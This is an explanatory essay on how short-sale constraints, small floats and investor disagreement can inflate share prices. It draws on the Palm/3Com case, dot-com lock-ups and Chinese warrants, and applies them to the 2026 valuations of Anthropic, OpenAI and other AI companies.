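On 2 March 2000 3Com, which sold computer networks, offered the public 5% of its subsidiary Palm, a maker of hand-held computers. It planned to give the other 95% to its own shareholders within the year, at a rate of about 1.525 Palm shares for each 3Com share. An investor who wanted Palm could buy it directly, or could buy 3Com and get the rest of 3Com's business as well. Lamont and Thaler (2003), in *Can the Market Add and Subtract?*, used the closing prices on Palm's first day to work out what that business was worth:

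Palm shares due to the owner of one 3Com share: 1.525 × $95.06 = $144.97

Price of one 3Com share: $81.81

Implied value of the rest of 3Com: $81.81 − $144.97 = −$63.16 per share

Across all of 3Com's shares, the implied value of everything it owned besides Palm was about −$22 billion. Yet its other businesses were profitable, and it held more than $10 a share in cash and securities. Varma's *Purported solution of Palm-3Com relative pricing puzzle* points out that investors valued what remained at about $5 billion after 3Com had handed over its Palm shares. Newspapers explained the anomaly the day after the offering, but it lasted for 47 trading days. Lamont and Thaler found eighteen offerings between 1996 and 2000 in which the parent had promised to hand over the rest of the shares, and in six of them the parent's other assets had a clearly negative implied value.

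The obvious trade was to buy 3Com and sell Palm short. On paper, the same trade in all six cases earned an average of 30% by the time the parent announced the handover date or, in one case, a takeover. But few investors could carry it out, because hardly anyone had Palm shares to lend. Short sellers had sold 19% of Palm's float by the first count after the offering, 45% a month later and 148% in July. (The figure can exceed 100% because the buyer of a borrowed share can lend it out again.) As short selling added to the supply of shares, Palm's price fell relative to 3Com's, much as Miller's argument implies. But part of the change came from news, since the gap closed when the tax authorities approved the handover.

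Option prices give a second estimate of what Palm was worth. On 17 March its shares cost $55.25. A pessimist could buy a put for $23.63 and sell a call for $10, both with a strike price of $55 and expiring in November. This amounted to agreeing to sell Palm for $55 in November, and $55 in November was worth about $52.75 in March. The pessimist was in effect selling Palm for 52.75 + 10 − 23.63 = $39.12, or 29% less than buyers of the actual shares were paying. Using options with about six months to run, Lamont and Thaler calculated that the rest of 3Com was worth $1.56 a share that day, whereas the actual share prices implied −$16.26. So option traders and 3Com's shareholders roughly agreed about Palm, and only the owners of its float paid more. They never held more than about $2.5 billion of its shares, but the price they set valued the whole company at around $50 billion.

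The Palm case is excellent evidence about short selling but much weaker evidence about disagreement, because even someone very optimistic about hand-held computers could have owned Palm more cheaply by buying 3Com. Lamont and Thaler call the people who bought Palm shares directly irrational, for want of a better word, and think many of them did not know about the alternatives.

The economist John Cochrane offered a kinder explanation in *Stocks as Money* (2003). People hold cash for transactions although it earns nothing. Cochrane argued that people who wanted to bet on Palm for a few hours or days similarly found it convenient to hold the heavily traded share itself, even if they expected its price to fall over the following months. This is plausible because a 29% loss spread over the roughly 170 trading days until November is about 0.2% a day, which a day trader would barely have noticed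 when the typical internet share moved by about 7% a day.

Cochrane's explanation of why traders bought is an alternative to the resale option, but it depends on the same shortage of shares. If short sellers could have created as many Palm shares as traders wanted, traders would have paid almost no premium for convenience.

### What happened when lock-ups ended

Internet companies usually sold only 15–20% of their shares when they listed, so the end of a lock-up could multiply the float by five or more. Ofek and Richardson measured the effect on the share prices of 305 companies. From ten days before the lock-up ended to ten days after, the average share lost 8.6% relative to an internet index. It lost 4.1% over the last five days of the lock-up alone, compared with 1.6% and 2.3% in two earlier studies of other companies. The float model allows for a fall like this, even on a date known in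 advance.

Ofek and Richardson also report a much larger effect, a fall of about a third over six months for lock-ups that ended before the crash. Most of this "fall" is the end of earlier outperformance. These shares beat the index by 0.23% a day in the six months before the lock-up ended, then kept pace with it in the six months afterwards. New supply may have ended the outperformance, but enthusiasm for a new listing may also fade with age, so the 8.6% is the safer estimate.

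Insiders sold gradually. In a typical month before the lock-up ended, fewer than one insider per company sold shares, and about four did in each of the next several months. Prices dropped slightly after these sales, by 0.7% relative to the index within three days. Ofek and Richardson interpret the drop as pessimistic opinion finally affecting prices. Insiders may also have known something bad about their companies, and it isn't possible to distinguish between these explanations with these data.

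Trading changed roughly as the float model predicts. Daily trading volume was 57% higher in the ten days after the lock-up ended than before. If the float grew fivefold, each free share changed hands less than a third as often as before. Some of that decline would have happened anyway, because former insiders do not all sell in the first two weeks.

Ofek and Richardson go further and suggest that new supply ended the boom. Between November 1999 and April 2000, the total value of shares released from lock-ups rose from $70 billion to $270 billion, and companies were also issuing more shares. Someone had to buy what insiders sold, and at some point the optimists may have run out of money. The timing fits, but there was only one crash, and the value of released shares grew partly because share prices did. After March 2000, companies whose lock-ups had ended also did no worse than those whose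 lock-ups had not. Ofek and Richardson reply that by then the optimists had lost faith in both groups. That may well be true, but then supply can explain the start of the fall better than its depth.

### How hard was it to bet against the boom?

In *Options and the Bubble* (2006), Robert Battalio and Paul Schultz dispute that short-sale constraints mattered much. They compared option and share prices from the same moments in the trading day and found almost no gap between the prices of internet shares and of equivalent positions built from options. They conclude that ordinary investors could have used options to bet against these shares cheaply. If so, the high prices can't be explained by pessimists having no way to act on their views.

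Ofek and Richardson's own figures lend this some support. Nearly a quarter of the option pairs for ordinary companies also failed their test, but probably far fewer ordinary shares were seriously hard to borrow, so some of the apparent violations were probably measurement errors.

The violations of put-call parity cannot all have been random errors. Ofek, Richardson and Whitelaw (2003), in *Limited Arbitrage and Short Sales Restrictions*, found that they mostly went in the direction that short-sale constraints would produce, whereas random errors should go both ways. The violations also predicted later returns. A strategy that used both the violations and stock lending rates could have earned more than 65% above normal over two and a half years, after borrowing costs. The most likely way to reconcile the evidence is that constraints were severe for a minority of shares, such as Palm, and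 mild for most of the sector.

One reason pessimists did not bet more against the shares they could short is that they risked heavy losses before prices fell. According to the draft of Ofek and Richardson's paper, more than 90% of internet shares rose by at least 80% in at least one month between January 1999 and February 2000. Spreading the bet over many companies still left a large risk, because a portfolio holding equal amounts of all of them gained 64% in its best month. A short seller who had bet a fund's entire capital against that portfolio would have lost nearly two-thirds of it in those 22 trading days. Buying put options limits the loss to their price, but puts on such volatile shares are expensive and can expire before the shares fall.

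### Why professionals bought instead

Fear of losses can explain why some professionals stayed away from technology shares, but not why many bought them. *Hedge Funds and the Technology Bubble* (Brunnermeier and Nagel, 2004) examined the holdings that 53 hedge fund managers had to report each quarter to the American regulator from 1998 to 2000. It defined the technology segment as the fifth of Nasdaq shares with the highest prices relative to sales. The segment quadrupled in value in about two years, then lost more than half of that gain by the end of 2000. Cheaper Nasdaq shares neither rose nor fell nearly as much.

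Hedge funds gave these technology shares more weight in their portfolios than the shares had in the market. The funds' reported holdings leave out short positions, so Brunnermeier and Nagel checked the funds' returns and found no sign that managers had offset these holdings by shorting. The funds' exposure peaked in September 1999, six months before the market did, and managers tended to sell each share before it collapsed and move into others that were still rising. A portfolio copying their technology holdings would have beaten similar shares by about 4.5% a quarter. They had no such advantage outside technology, which suggests that they understood the boom and were exploiting it.

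Their behavior makes sense if no fund could end the boom alone. Even the largest hedge funds rarely had more than $20 billion, while Nasdaq shares were worth over $5 trillion in 1999. A manager who thought the shares overpriced but expected others to keep buying could earn more by holding on than by selling. The price would fall only when enough managers sold at about the same time, and none of them knew when that would happen. Avoiding technology shares was also risky. Tiger Management had the least exposure to them of the large managers, and it closed before the crash.

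In *Who Drove and Burst the Tech Bubble?* (2011), John Griffin and colleagues studied a wider range of investors. From 1997 to March 2000, institutions bought more of the newly available technology shares than individuals did. Hedge funds were the most aggressive buyers, while investment advisers and mutual funds put in the most money, even after allowing for the cash savers were adding to those funds. When prices began to fall in March 2000, institutions sold heavily and individuals, especially customers of discount brokers, bought faster than before.

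This fits badly with the idea that amateurs pushed prices up while professionals stayed out. Ofek and Richardson's ownership figures are compatible with this evidence, because they cover only pure internet companies in a single month, and some institutions may already have sold by then. Some professionals were enthusiasts themselves. Internet companies made up 26% of the University of Chicago's reported shareholdings and 52% of Yale's. But the hedge funds look more like group one in Harrison and Kreps's example, which buys shares to sell them to somebody more optimistic.

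### Evidence from other markets

A single boom cannot show whether disagreement usually makes shares expensive. *Differences of Opinion and the Cross-Section of Stock Returns* (Diether, Malloy and Scherbina, 2001) measured disagreement across the American market by the spread of analysts' profit forecasts. Shares with widely spread forecasts later did worse than otherwise similar shares, which counts against treating disagreement as merely a sign of risk. *Price of Analyst Disagreement* (2026) lists six later or contemporary studies that also link disagreement to low returns. But the effect in the 2001 study was strongest among small companies and shares that had recently done badly, so it is an uncertain guide to companies worth a trillion dollars. Analysts' forecasts are also only a stand-in for the opinions of people who buy shares.

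Chinese put warrants provide a cleaner test of the resale option. A put warrant is a tradable right to sell a share at a fixed price by a set date. If the fixed price is 5 yuan and the share costs 20, the warrant will pay nothing unless the share loses more than three-quarters of its value by then. Xiong and Yu (2009), in *The Chinese Warrants Bubble*, studied more than a dozen warrants that between 2005 and 2008 became almost certain to expire worthless, as anyone could see from the price of the underlying share. The published version, *The Chinese warrants bubble* (2011), reports that investors still paid substantial prices for the warrants and traded the whole supply more than three times a day. It attributes the bubble to the combination of short-sale constraints and differing beliefs.

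Almost nobody could have bought such a warrant for its final payoff, so the buyers must have expected to resell it. This is the best evidence outside a laboratory that the prospect of resale alone can support a price. It fits less well with the kind of disagreement Harrison and Kreps described, because there was so little about the warrants' final value to disagree on. Pearson, Yang and Zhang, in *Feedback Trading and the Chinese Put Warrants Bubble*, traced the buying to a feedback loop in which investors responded to their own earlier returns, much like the momentum-chasing in the experiment with language models.

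These episodes therefore support the resale option more than Miller's account of why pessimists don't trade on their views. When a float is tiny and the shares are nearly impossible to borrow, a few optimists can set an absurd price, as they did for Palm. But a whole sector can become overpriced even when its shares are cheap to borrow, if betting against the boom is dangerous and joining it is profitable. Even investors who think the shares are overpriced may then help to push them up.

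## Are AI companies priced by their optimists today?

While frontier laboratories were private, optimists set their prices because hardly anyone could short their shares. Since Anthropic listed on 19 November 2026, it has been less clear whether optimists set its price. Investors disagree widely about its value and few of its shares are free to trade, but pessimists can now short them, and there is still no official figure for the cost of doing so. The theory fits the largest AI companies, such as Nvidia and Alphabet, rather badly, because their shares are plentiful and few investors choose to short them.

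### The private years

According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic's valuation rose from $380 billion in February 2026 to $965 billion in May. Anthropic raised $65 billion in the May round (Anthropic, 2026), so the buyers of less than 7% of the company set a price for all of it. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI expected a valuation of $852 billion in March after raising $122 billion.

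Private rounds shut out most optimists as well as the pessimists. The most optimistic eligible investors set the price, and some outsiders would apparently have paid more. Protos' *Crypto traders paid 8,700% annualized fees to bet on Anthropic* describes a market in contracts that tracked Anthropic's valuation without delivering any shares. In such markets, optimists pay pessimists a regular fee when more money is betting on a rise than on a fall. As Anthropic's valuation neared $1 trillion, some optimists paid 1% an hour. At that rate, the valuation would have had to reach $88 trillion within a year just to cover the fee. The market capped total bets at a small amount, so the fee is weak evidence of how much money held such views. The cap probably also kept out pessimists who would gladly have collected the fee.

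Anthropic's valuation rose from $965 billion to $1.5 trillion in six months. If a handful of enthusiasts had inflated the private price, the valuation should have fallen when the listing opened the company to everyone. The rise is therefore evidence against the idea that Anthropic looked expensive only because its shares were private. It is far from conclusive, because some of the increase reflects growth in the business and the public price may be too optimistic as well.

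### Bets against the suppliers

Sceptics who could not short the laboratories bet against companies that sell to them, such as Oracle and CoreWeave, which rent out computing power. The venture capitalist Tomasz Tunguz mentions heavy bets against AI shares by the investors Michael Burry and Leopold Aschenbrenner. Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, is best known for predicting very fast AI progress, so a bet against an AI company is not always a bet against AI. By mid-2026, Tunguz found, short sellers had concentrated on certain kinds of company:

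| Type of company | Median proportion of shares sold short |
|---|---|
| AI cloud companies, such as CoreWeave | 16.8% |
| Developer tools and infrastructure software | 9.5% |
| Business software and AI applications | 8.9% |
| Nvidia (a single company) | 1.2% |
| Largest cloud companies, such as Amazon and Microsoft | 1.1% |

Short sellers had sold more than a third of SoundHound AI's shares and nearly a third of C3.ai's, both fairly small companies. Tunguz interprets the pattern as doubt about companies that still need to raise more money or that depend on demand that may not arrive.

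Betting against such companies can be very expensive. *CoreWeave shares surge amid short sellers' pain* reports that CoreWeave's shares nearly quadrupled within months of its listing in March 2025. Short sellers, who had sold 32% of the float, had lost $1.6 billion on paper and were paying more than 150% a year to borrow the shares. At that rate, the share price has to fall by more than about 12.5% a month for the bet to make money. Even so, Charles Schwab's *Short Interest Monitor* (2026) lists CoreWeave among the companies with the biggest jumps in short selling in early June 2026.

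Shorting a supplier is also an unreliable substitute for shorting a laboratory. On 23 November 2026, Nvidia's board approved the return of Jensen Huang, its ousted chief executive. *Anthropic Fizzles While the Market Sizzles* (Moadel, 2026) reported that by that afternoon CoreWeave had risen 21% and Oracle 12%, while Anthropic had fallen 4%. A sceptic who had shorted CoreWeave as a substitute for Anthropic would have lost about a fifth of the stake that day, even though Anthropic fell. Such bets also don't directly lower a laboratory's valuation. If anything, they cause doubts about the laboratories to lower the share prices of other companies.

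### What Anthropic sold, and for how much

Anthropic first proposed to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. On 18 November it announced that the offer would be 980 million shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). Demand must have been strong for both the number of shares and the price to rise. Even so, the resulting valuation of $1.5 trillion was below the $2 trillion that investors had expected, according to *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race* (Pejic, 2026).

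Reports of the amount raised range from $81 billion to almost $120 billion because they count different sales.

| Amount raised | What it includes |
|---|---|
| $81.3 billion | The 980 million shares in the original offer |
| $93.5 billion | The original offer and 147 million extra shares |
| $107.3 billion | The original offer and a private placement of $26 billion |
| $119.5 billion | The original offer, the extra shares and the private placement |

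The extra shares came from an option that Anthropic had given the underwriters, the banks that ran the offer. The banks used the full option, which raised the total to $119.5 billion by the second day of trading (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic shares fall over 10% as its total raise hits $119.5bn*). About $2 billion of this went to co-founders who sold some of their own shares.

In the private placement, Anthropic sold another 313 million shares at $83 to AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026). All seven supply chips or computing power to the AI industry. A supplier that invests in an AI laboratory can expect some of the money to come back as orders, so it may be willing to pay more than the shares are worth to an ordinary investor. Their participation is therefore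 weak evidence that $83 was a reasonable price.

### How far apart are the valuations?

The first condition of the theory, wide disagreement, is easily met. Analysts at banks and brokers publish price targets, which usually forecast where a share will trade in a year. *Dario and Daniela Amodei ring the Nasdaq bell as Anthropic starts trading* (Dina, 2026) reported that five analysts rated Anthropic a buy on the first day of trading, with an average target of about $116 and a highest target of $150. A few days later, *Anthropic Tumbles 9%, Trades Below IPO Price Despite Canaccord's $135 Target* (Moadel, 2026) reported another bullish target, Canaccord's $135. New Constructs' lower valuation of $144 billion comes to about $8 a share. The highest of these figures is nearly nineteen times the lowest.

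Price targets can differ from fundamental values, because an analyst who expects others to become more enthusiastic may set a target above what they think the business is worth. The targets also leave out many pessimists. One analyst, Jay Goldberg of Seaport Global, began covering Anthropic without giving a rating or target.

Even professional short sellers disagree about the industry. The Economist's *AI bubble fears in focus*, from May 2026, interviewed three of America's best-known. Jim Chanos saw exuberance like that of 2021 or the dot-com years. Carson Block did not see a big bubble, because the most valuable companies had increased their earnings so much. Andrew Left thought prices might deflate but not crash.

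Wide disagreement among investors does not show that the $83 offer price was at the optimistic end of their valuations. Damodaran's valuation of $1.48 trillion, based on expected cash flows, almost matches the company's value at that price. An investor could therefore justify paying $83 without being an extreme optimist, though there is no way to know how close Damodaran's valuation is to the average investor's.

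### How small is the float?

Anthropic and its co-founders sold 1.127 billion shares to the public. That was about 8.4% of the 13.4 billion shares in existence after the sale, according to figures that MarketWatch took from the prospectus. It was only about 6% of the $1.5 trillion valuation, because that valuation is "fully diluted", as Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026) notes. It also counts shares that may be issued later, such as those promised to employees, which brings the total to about 18 billion ($1.5 trillion divided by the $83 share price). The existing shares alone were worth about $1.1 trillion.

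By either measure the float was small, even compared with the 15–20% that dot-com companies usually sold. But Anthropic's optimists had to come up with $93.5 billion at the offer price, whereas Palm's had to hold only about $2.5 billion of shares. The price had to be low enough to attract the least optimistic of the buyers Anthropic needed, which could be one reason the valuation fell short of $2 trillion.

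The float will not stay this small. Anthropic let staff sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day, and MarketWatch lists the dates on which more shares become free to trade:

| Date | Shares released, at most | Total free to trade, at most | Multiple of shares sold in the offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First day of trading | 315 million | 1.44 billion | 1.3 |
| 15 December 2026 | 303 million | 1.75 billion | 1.5 |
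| 5 January 2027 | 303 million | 2.05 billion | 1.8 |
| 19 January 2027 | 353 million | 2.40 billion | 2.1 |
| 2 February 2027 | 353 million | 2.75 billion | 2.4 |
| Shortly after the results for 2026 | 1.7 billion | 4.45 billion | 4.0 |

More releases follow after each earnings report, roughly every two weeks, until all the shares can be sold. The lock-ups cover about 15.5 billion shares, including some that do not exist yet. Not every holder will sell. Amazon, which owns nearly 15% of the company, and Google, which owns about 14%, may have strategic reasons to keep their shares.

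In Hong and colleagues' model, a fourfold increase in the float (the shares that can trade) would remove nearly all of a moderate speculative premium, unless investors willing to take the risk arrived just as quickly. If such a premium makes up much of Anthropic's share price, the shares should therefore underperform those of similar companies in early 2027. The effect of any single release date will be harder to detect than in the dot-com years. The release on 15 December adds at most about a fifth to the float, whereas the end of a dot-com lock-up could multiply it by five at once.

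### The first two weeks of trading

| Date | Anthropic's share price |
|---|---|
| 18 November | $83 (offer price) |
| 19 November | Opened at $111.50, rose to about $115, closed at $97.17 |
| 20 November | Fell as low as $83.05 |
| 24 November | Fell as low as $75.85, then recovered to about $82 |
| 1 December | Rose above $110 |

Investors traded 857 million shares on the first day, about three-quarters of the shares sold in the offer. Both the resale models and Miller's argument can explain this heavy turnover. In a popular offer, the banks share out a limited number of shares at a fixed price, and many go to investors who are not the most enthusiastic. When trading starts, investors who wanted more shares buy them from those who are happy to take a quick profit, so the shares need to change hands only once. Turnover would support the resale models if it stayed unusually high for months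 after this initial reshuffle.

The buyers included both amateurs and professionals. Anthropic set aside up to 20% of the offer for individual investors, according to *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026). Yet most of the clients who manage their own investments at Vanguard, a large American fund company, stayed out, according to *Anthropic stock sinks 8.5% as AI selloff swamps record-setting IPO* (Almazora, 2026). Others were keen enough to use unusual routes, and within six days about 120,000 people held digital tokens linked to Anthropic's shares, according to *앤트로픽, 공모가 밑돌았는데 솔라나 토큰화 주식 보유자는 6일 만에 약 12만 명* (채, 2026). Among professional optimists, Cathie Wood's investment firm ARK spent $90.8 million on the shares, only about a tenth of one per cent of the float.

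Anthropic's share price fell 34% from its first-day high to its fourth-day low, then gained 45% in a week. Some of this movement followed the wider market. *The blame game has begun over Anthropic's turbulent trading debut* (The Wall Street Journal, 2026) recorded a low on 20 November five cents above the offer price. That day, shares in the Japanese technology investor SoftBank fell 14.5% and Taiwan's stock market fell 6.7%. Investors were also reacting to news that Apple planned its own AI agent.

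The fall on 23 November is harder to attribute to the market, because the Nasdaq 100 index of large technology companies was up nearly 6% that afternoon. Moadel points to the shares that insiders would soon be able to sell and to concerns about how the company is governed. Investors had known about both from the prospectus, so under the float model they should already have allowed for them. But a price set by a limited group of optimists can also fall simply because they have bought as much as they want.

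Anthropic's share price passed $110 on 1 December, bringing its fully diluted valuation to about $2 trillion, the figure investors had hoped for before the listing. Pejic attributes the rise to the company's inclusion in an MSCI index of large companies, and to news that its models might have broken some encryption standards. Only the encryption news would be about the business. Inclusion in the index could raise the price because funds that track an index have to buy the shares in it whatever the price. On 2 December, the fund company Direxion announced that a smaller index, for companies worth trillions, had also added Anthropic.

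Index funds fit awkwardly into Miller's argument because they buy shares without estimating a company's value. Their purchases leave fewer shares for other investors, so a smaller and more optimistic group can hold the remainder, and the price rises. But index funds also lend out many of their shares for a fee, which makes short selling easier. Inclusion in an index may therefore raise the price at first and later help pessimists lower it. The size of the first effect is unclear because the encryption news arrived in the same week.

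### Can pessimists bet against Anthropic?

Pessimistic investors can bet against Anthropic's shares. On 22 November, three days after the listing, *How to Short Anthropic (ANT)* (2026), from the fund company Leverage Shares by Themes, was already promoting two funds that bet against the share, ANDD and ANSS. It also explained how to use short sales and put options.

Funds of this kind, called inverse funds, aim to gain when a share falls on a given day. Buyers can lose only what they put in and don't need to borrow anything, so the funds are open to many people who could not or would not sell short themselves. But they are poorly suited to long-term bets. Suppose a share rises 10% one day and returns to its starting price the next, a fall of 9.1%. A fund that delivers the opposite of each day's movement loses 10% and then gains 9.1%, which leaves it down 1.8%. With a share as volatile as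 Anthropic's, such losses add up quickly, and a pessimist who is right about the next two years could still lose money. The funds also usually rely on banks that protect themselves by shorting the share, so the funds do not avoid the cost of borrowing it.

There are no official figures yet on how many Anthropic shares investors have sold short. American brokers report short positions twice a month, and the totals appear more than a week later. Anthropic listed after the mid-November count, so the first totals to include it will be those for the end of November, due in the second week of December. Investing.com's headline *Anthropic short interest climbs as IPO lockup expiry nears* suggests that pessimists are becoming more active. That would make sense, since a short seller who expects insiders to sell has good reason to sell first.

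There is no official figure for the borrowing fee either, but option prices can give an estimate through put-call parity, which Ofek and Richardson applied to internet shares. If a share costs $100 and an equivalent six-month position in options costs $99, a lasting gap of this size suggests that borrowing the share costs about 2% a year.

### Does low short interest mean that investors agree?

Werner thinks that the scarcity of pessimists weakens the case for an AI bubble. In January 2026 he accepted that optimists seemed to dominate the market and that prices largely reflected their views. But he saw little evidence of widespread short selling or other bets against AI shares, and he concluded that the question was still open. If nearly everyone is optimistic, prices may still be too high, but not because pessimists are kept from trading on their views. Increasing the float or making short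 selling cheaper would then bring out no hidden pessimism, and prices would fall only when investors changed their minds.

This argument is weak because Werner's own model forbids short sales, so a bubble there involves no short selling. Severe constraints on short selling would therefore produce a low figure. Constraints in real markets are seldom so complete, and a bubble will usually attract some short sellers, but not necessarily many. In early 2000, short sellers had sold only 1.6% of the median internet company's shares, not much more than the 1.2% that Tunguz found for Nvidia.

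The number of borrowed shares has to be read together with the fee:

| | Low borrowing fee | High borrowing fee |
|---|---|---|
| Few shares sold short | Few investors want to bet against the share, or those who do are afraid or not allowed to | Pessimists want to bet, but lenders have few shares |
| Many shares sold short | Pessimists are betting freely and lowering the price | Many pessimists are competing for scarce shares |

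CoreWeave in mid-2025 belongs in the bottom right. Nvidia and the largest cloud companies almost certainly belong in the top left. They have enormous numbers of shares in circulation, many held by institutions that lend them, so a shortage of shares to borrow is unlikely to be what holds short sellers back. Even short positions of 1.2% in Nvidia amounted to roughly $60 billion in the spring of 2026, when the company was worth about $5.2 trillion.

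The fee also limits how much overpricing a shortage of shares can explain. Suppose that borrowing a share costs 1% of its price a year and that a pessimist expects the price to return to a sensible level within two years. Shorting the share is then worthwhile if it seems more than about 2% too expensive. At CoreWeave's fee of 150% a year, borrowing a share for two months costs 25% of its price, so shorting it for that long is worthwhile only if it seems more than 25% too expensive. If Anthropic's fee turns out to be a fraction of one per cent, a lack of shares to borrow cannot be keeping its price far above what pessimists think it is worth.

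A low fee for borrowing shares would not prove that investors agree, however, because fear and professional obstacles can also keep pessimists from shorting. Both affected the short sellers in the Economist's article. Chanos closed his firm to outside investors in 2023 after clients withdrew their money. An investigation by the Department of Justice led Block to move into other kinds of investing, and Left was facing seventeen counts of securities fraud. All three thought it impossible to predict when the market would turn. Left expected to place his bets only after prices had fallen 15–20%. If other pessimists also wait for prices to fall, they will do little to restrain the rise, however low the fee.

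Pessimists have become more active since Werner wrote. Equibles' *Short Interest Rose in 14 of 16 AI Stocks in Early November* found increases even in shares whose prices were rising. These increases make universal agreement a less plausible explanation, but they also make the market look less like one in which optimists alone set prices.

Werner's doubts about short-sale constraints seem justified for the largest companies. If their prices are too high, shared optimism and fear of betting against them too early are more likely causes than a shortage of shares to borrow. This also applies to Google DeepMind, whose parent company has been publicly traded for decades. The argument is much weaker for a newly listed laboratory with a small float, and it does not apply to private ones.

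### SpaceX and OpenAI

SpaceX, which owns the AI laboratory xAI, listed in June 2026. Its valuation had risen from $800 billion in 2025 to $1.25 trillion after the two companies merged in February. Existing shareholders sold no shares in the offer, according to The Standard's *Anthropic plans to publicly unveil IPO prospectus after Labor Day*, so the initial float consisted only of new shares. Lock-ups at SpaceX must also end eventually, and insiders at both companies may then seek buyers among many of the same optimists.

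SpaceX is a less useful test than Anthropic, because one share covers rockets, satellites and AI. Someone who doubts only xAI has to bet against the rest of the company too. In Scheinkman and Xiong's model, combining businesses reduces the premium when good news for one is bad news for the other. It may not reduce SpaceX's premium, because the company plans to put data centres in orbit, which ties its AI business to its rockets. People who believe in that plan are likely to be optimistic about both. Chanos treats the plan as a sign of how far the boom has gone.

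OpenAI remains private and plans to list in 2027, according to *Anthropic shares close 17% above their IPO price* (Stan, 2026). It is now seeking a private valuation of $1.25 trillion, almost 50% higher than in March but lower than it had previously sought. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said in the week of Anthropic's listing that demand for AI shares far exceeded supply. But Altman has shares to sell, and the reduced target is hard to reconcile with his claim unless most of the demand is at lower prices.

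Pejic argues that Anthropic's listing has trapped OpenAI because investors will now compare the two companies. He expects that if OpenAI lists, it will be valued at much less than $1.25 trillion, which would leave it with less money and damage its reputation. This is one commentator's forecast, but the listing has changed how investors can judge OpenAI's price. When both companies were private, each could justify its price by pointing to the other's latest funding round, and neither price took sceptics into account. OpenAI's investors can now compare it with a share that anyone can buy and pessimists can short. Anthropic's listing may therefore have brought some pessimism into OpenAI's price, even though shorting OpenAI itself is still nearly impossible.

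## What else could explain the prices of AI companies?

AI companies could have high prices even if all investors agreed about them. Their revenue may be growing fast enough to justify the prices. Uncertainty about long-run growth may make the shares more valuable to everyone. Or high prices may lead to the investment that later justifies them. None of these explanations involves pessimists who cannot act on their views. If they fully explain the prices, releasing more shares or making short selling cheaper should barely change them.

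### Revenue and profit in 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI each increased their revenue by about half between the second and third quarters of 2026. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) gives Anthropic's results from its amended prospectus, and *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) gives OpenAI's results. In the last row, annualised revenue is the quarter's revenue multiplied by four.

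| Third quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $17.0 billion | $10 billion |
| Growth since the second quarter | 47% | Almost 50% |
| Adjusted operating margin | 15% | −109% |
| The same margin in the second quarter | 19% | −150% |
| Valuation | $1.5 trillion (offer price) | $1.25 trillion (sought) |
| Valuation divided by annualised revenue | 22 | 31 |

The adjusted margins leave out share-based pay and, at Anthropic, a charge for matching employees' donations. With those costs included, Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million. It blames the loss mainly on short-term contracts for computing capacity, on which it spent $5 billion, according to Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026). OpenAI's adjusted loss was $10.9 billion. Its share-based pay was another $2.6 billion, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大*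 (2026). The two amounts add up to about 24 times Anthropic's loss, the same ratio that Pejic gives.

OpenAI is therefore asking for a higher price per dollar of revenue than Anthropic, despite far larger losses. Accounting explains some of the gap, because Anthropic counts all the revenue from sales through its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some of these sales. OpenAI's revenue was also growing quickly within the quarter, and it told investors that the annual rate had reached about $50 billion by the end of September, which would lower its price-to-revenue ratio to 25. The rest of the gap is hard to explain by earnings alone, though OpenAI has yet to find investors at the price it is asking.

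Earnings do much better at explaining how Anthropic's valuation changed during 2026:

| Date of valuation | Valuation | Annualised revenue | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | $380 billion | $19 billion (first quarter) | 20 |
| May | $965 billion | $46 billion (second quarter) | 21 |
| November | $1.5 trillion | $68 billion (third quarter) | 22 |

The valuation and revenue both almost quadrupled, so the ratio of valuation to revenue hardly moved, even when the listing let sceptics trade the shares. The November ratio is probably a little too high because fourth-quarter figures are not out yet.

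A steady ratio does not show that investors had worked out what the company would earn. Revenue growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, which should have lowered the ratio, while better margins than at the start of the year should have raised it. These effects may have cancelled out, or investors may just have multiplied the latest revenue by about twenty. In *The Anthropic IPO Arrives*, Damodaran (2026) recalls arguing a week before the prospectus came out that investors would price both laboratories this way, using measures such as annualised revenue, instead of valuing them.

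### What growth does $1.5 trillion require?

A simple calculation shows what a buyer at the offer price has to believe. Suppose that Anthropic pays no dividends and issues no further shares for ten years, and that its shares then cost 20 times its yearly profit. For the buyer to earn a return of r a year,

revenue in ten years = $1.5 trillion × (1 + r)¹⁰ / (20 × profit margin)

With a return of 10% a year and a profit margin of 25% after tax, revenue has to reach $778 billion, up from $68 billion now. That takes growth of 28% a year for a decade. Other assumptions give other rates:

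| Profit margin in ten years | Growth needed for a 5% return | For a 10% return | For a 15% return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 28% | 34% | 40% |
| 25% | 22% | 28% | 33% |
| 35% | 18% | 23% | 29% |

These rates are hard to achieve. In Ofek and Richardson's data, only about one company in fifty increased its earnings by more than 31% a year for a decade. But few companies have ever grown by 47% in a quarter, and fast early growth makes the required growth in later years much lower. If revenue doubles in the first year, it has to grow by only 21% a year for the other nine to reach the middle case. If it triples, 16% is enough.

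A buyer's return therefore depends heavily on Anthropic's revenue in 2027. *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) considers an investor who buys at a valuation of $2 trillion, and assumes that after 2027 Anthropic matches Alphabet's best ten-year growth. If 2027 revenue is about $82 billion, the investor earns 2.2% to 4.5% a year over the decade, less than the roughly 5% that American government bonds pay. If it is about $193 billion, the investor earns 11.4% to 13.9% a year. Anthropic's record is too short to tell which is more likely.

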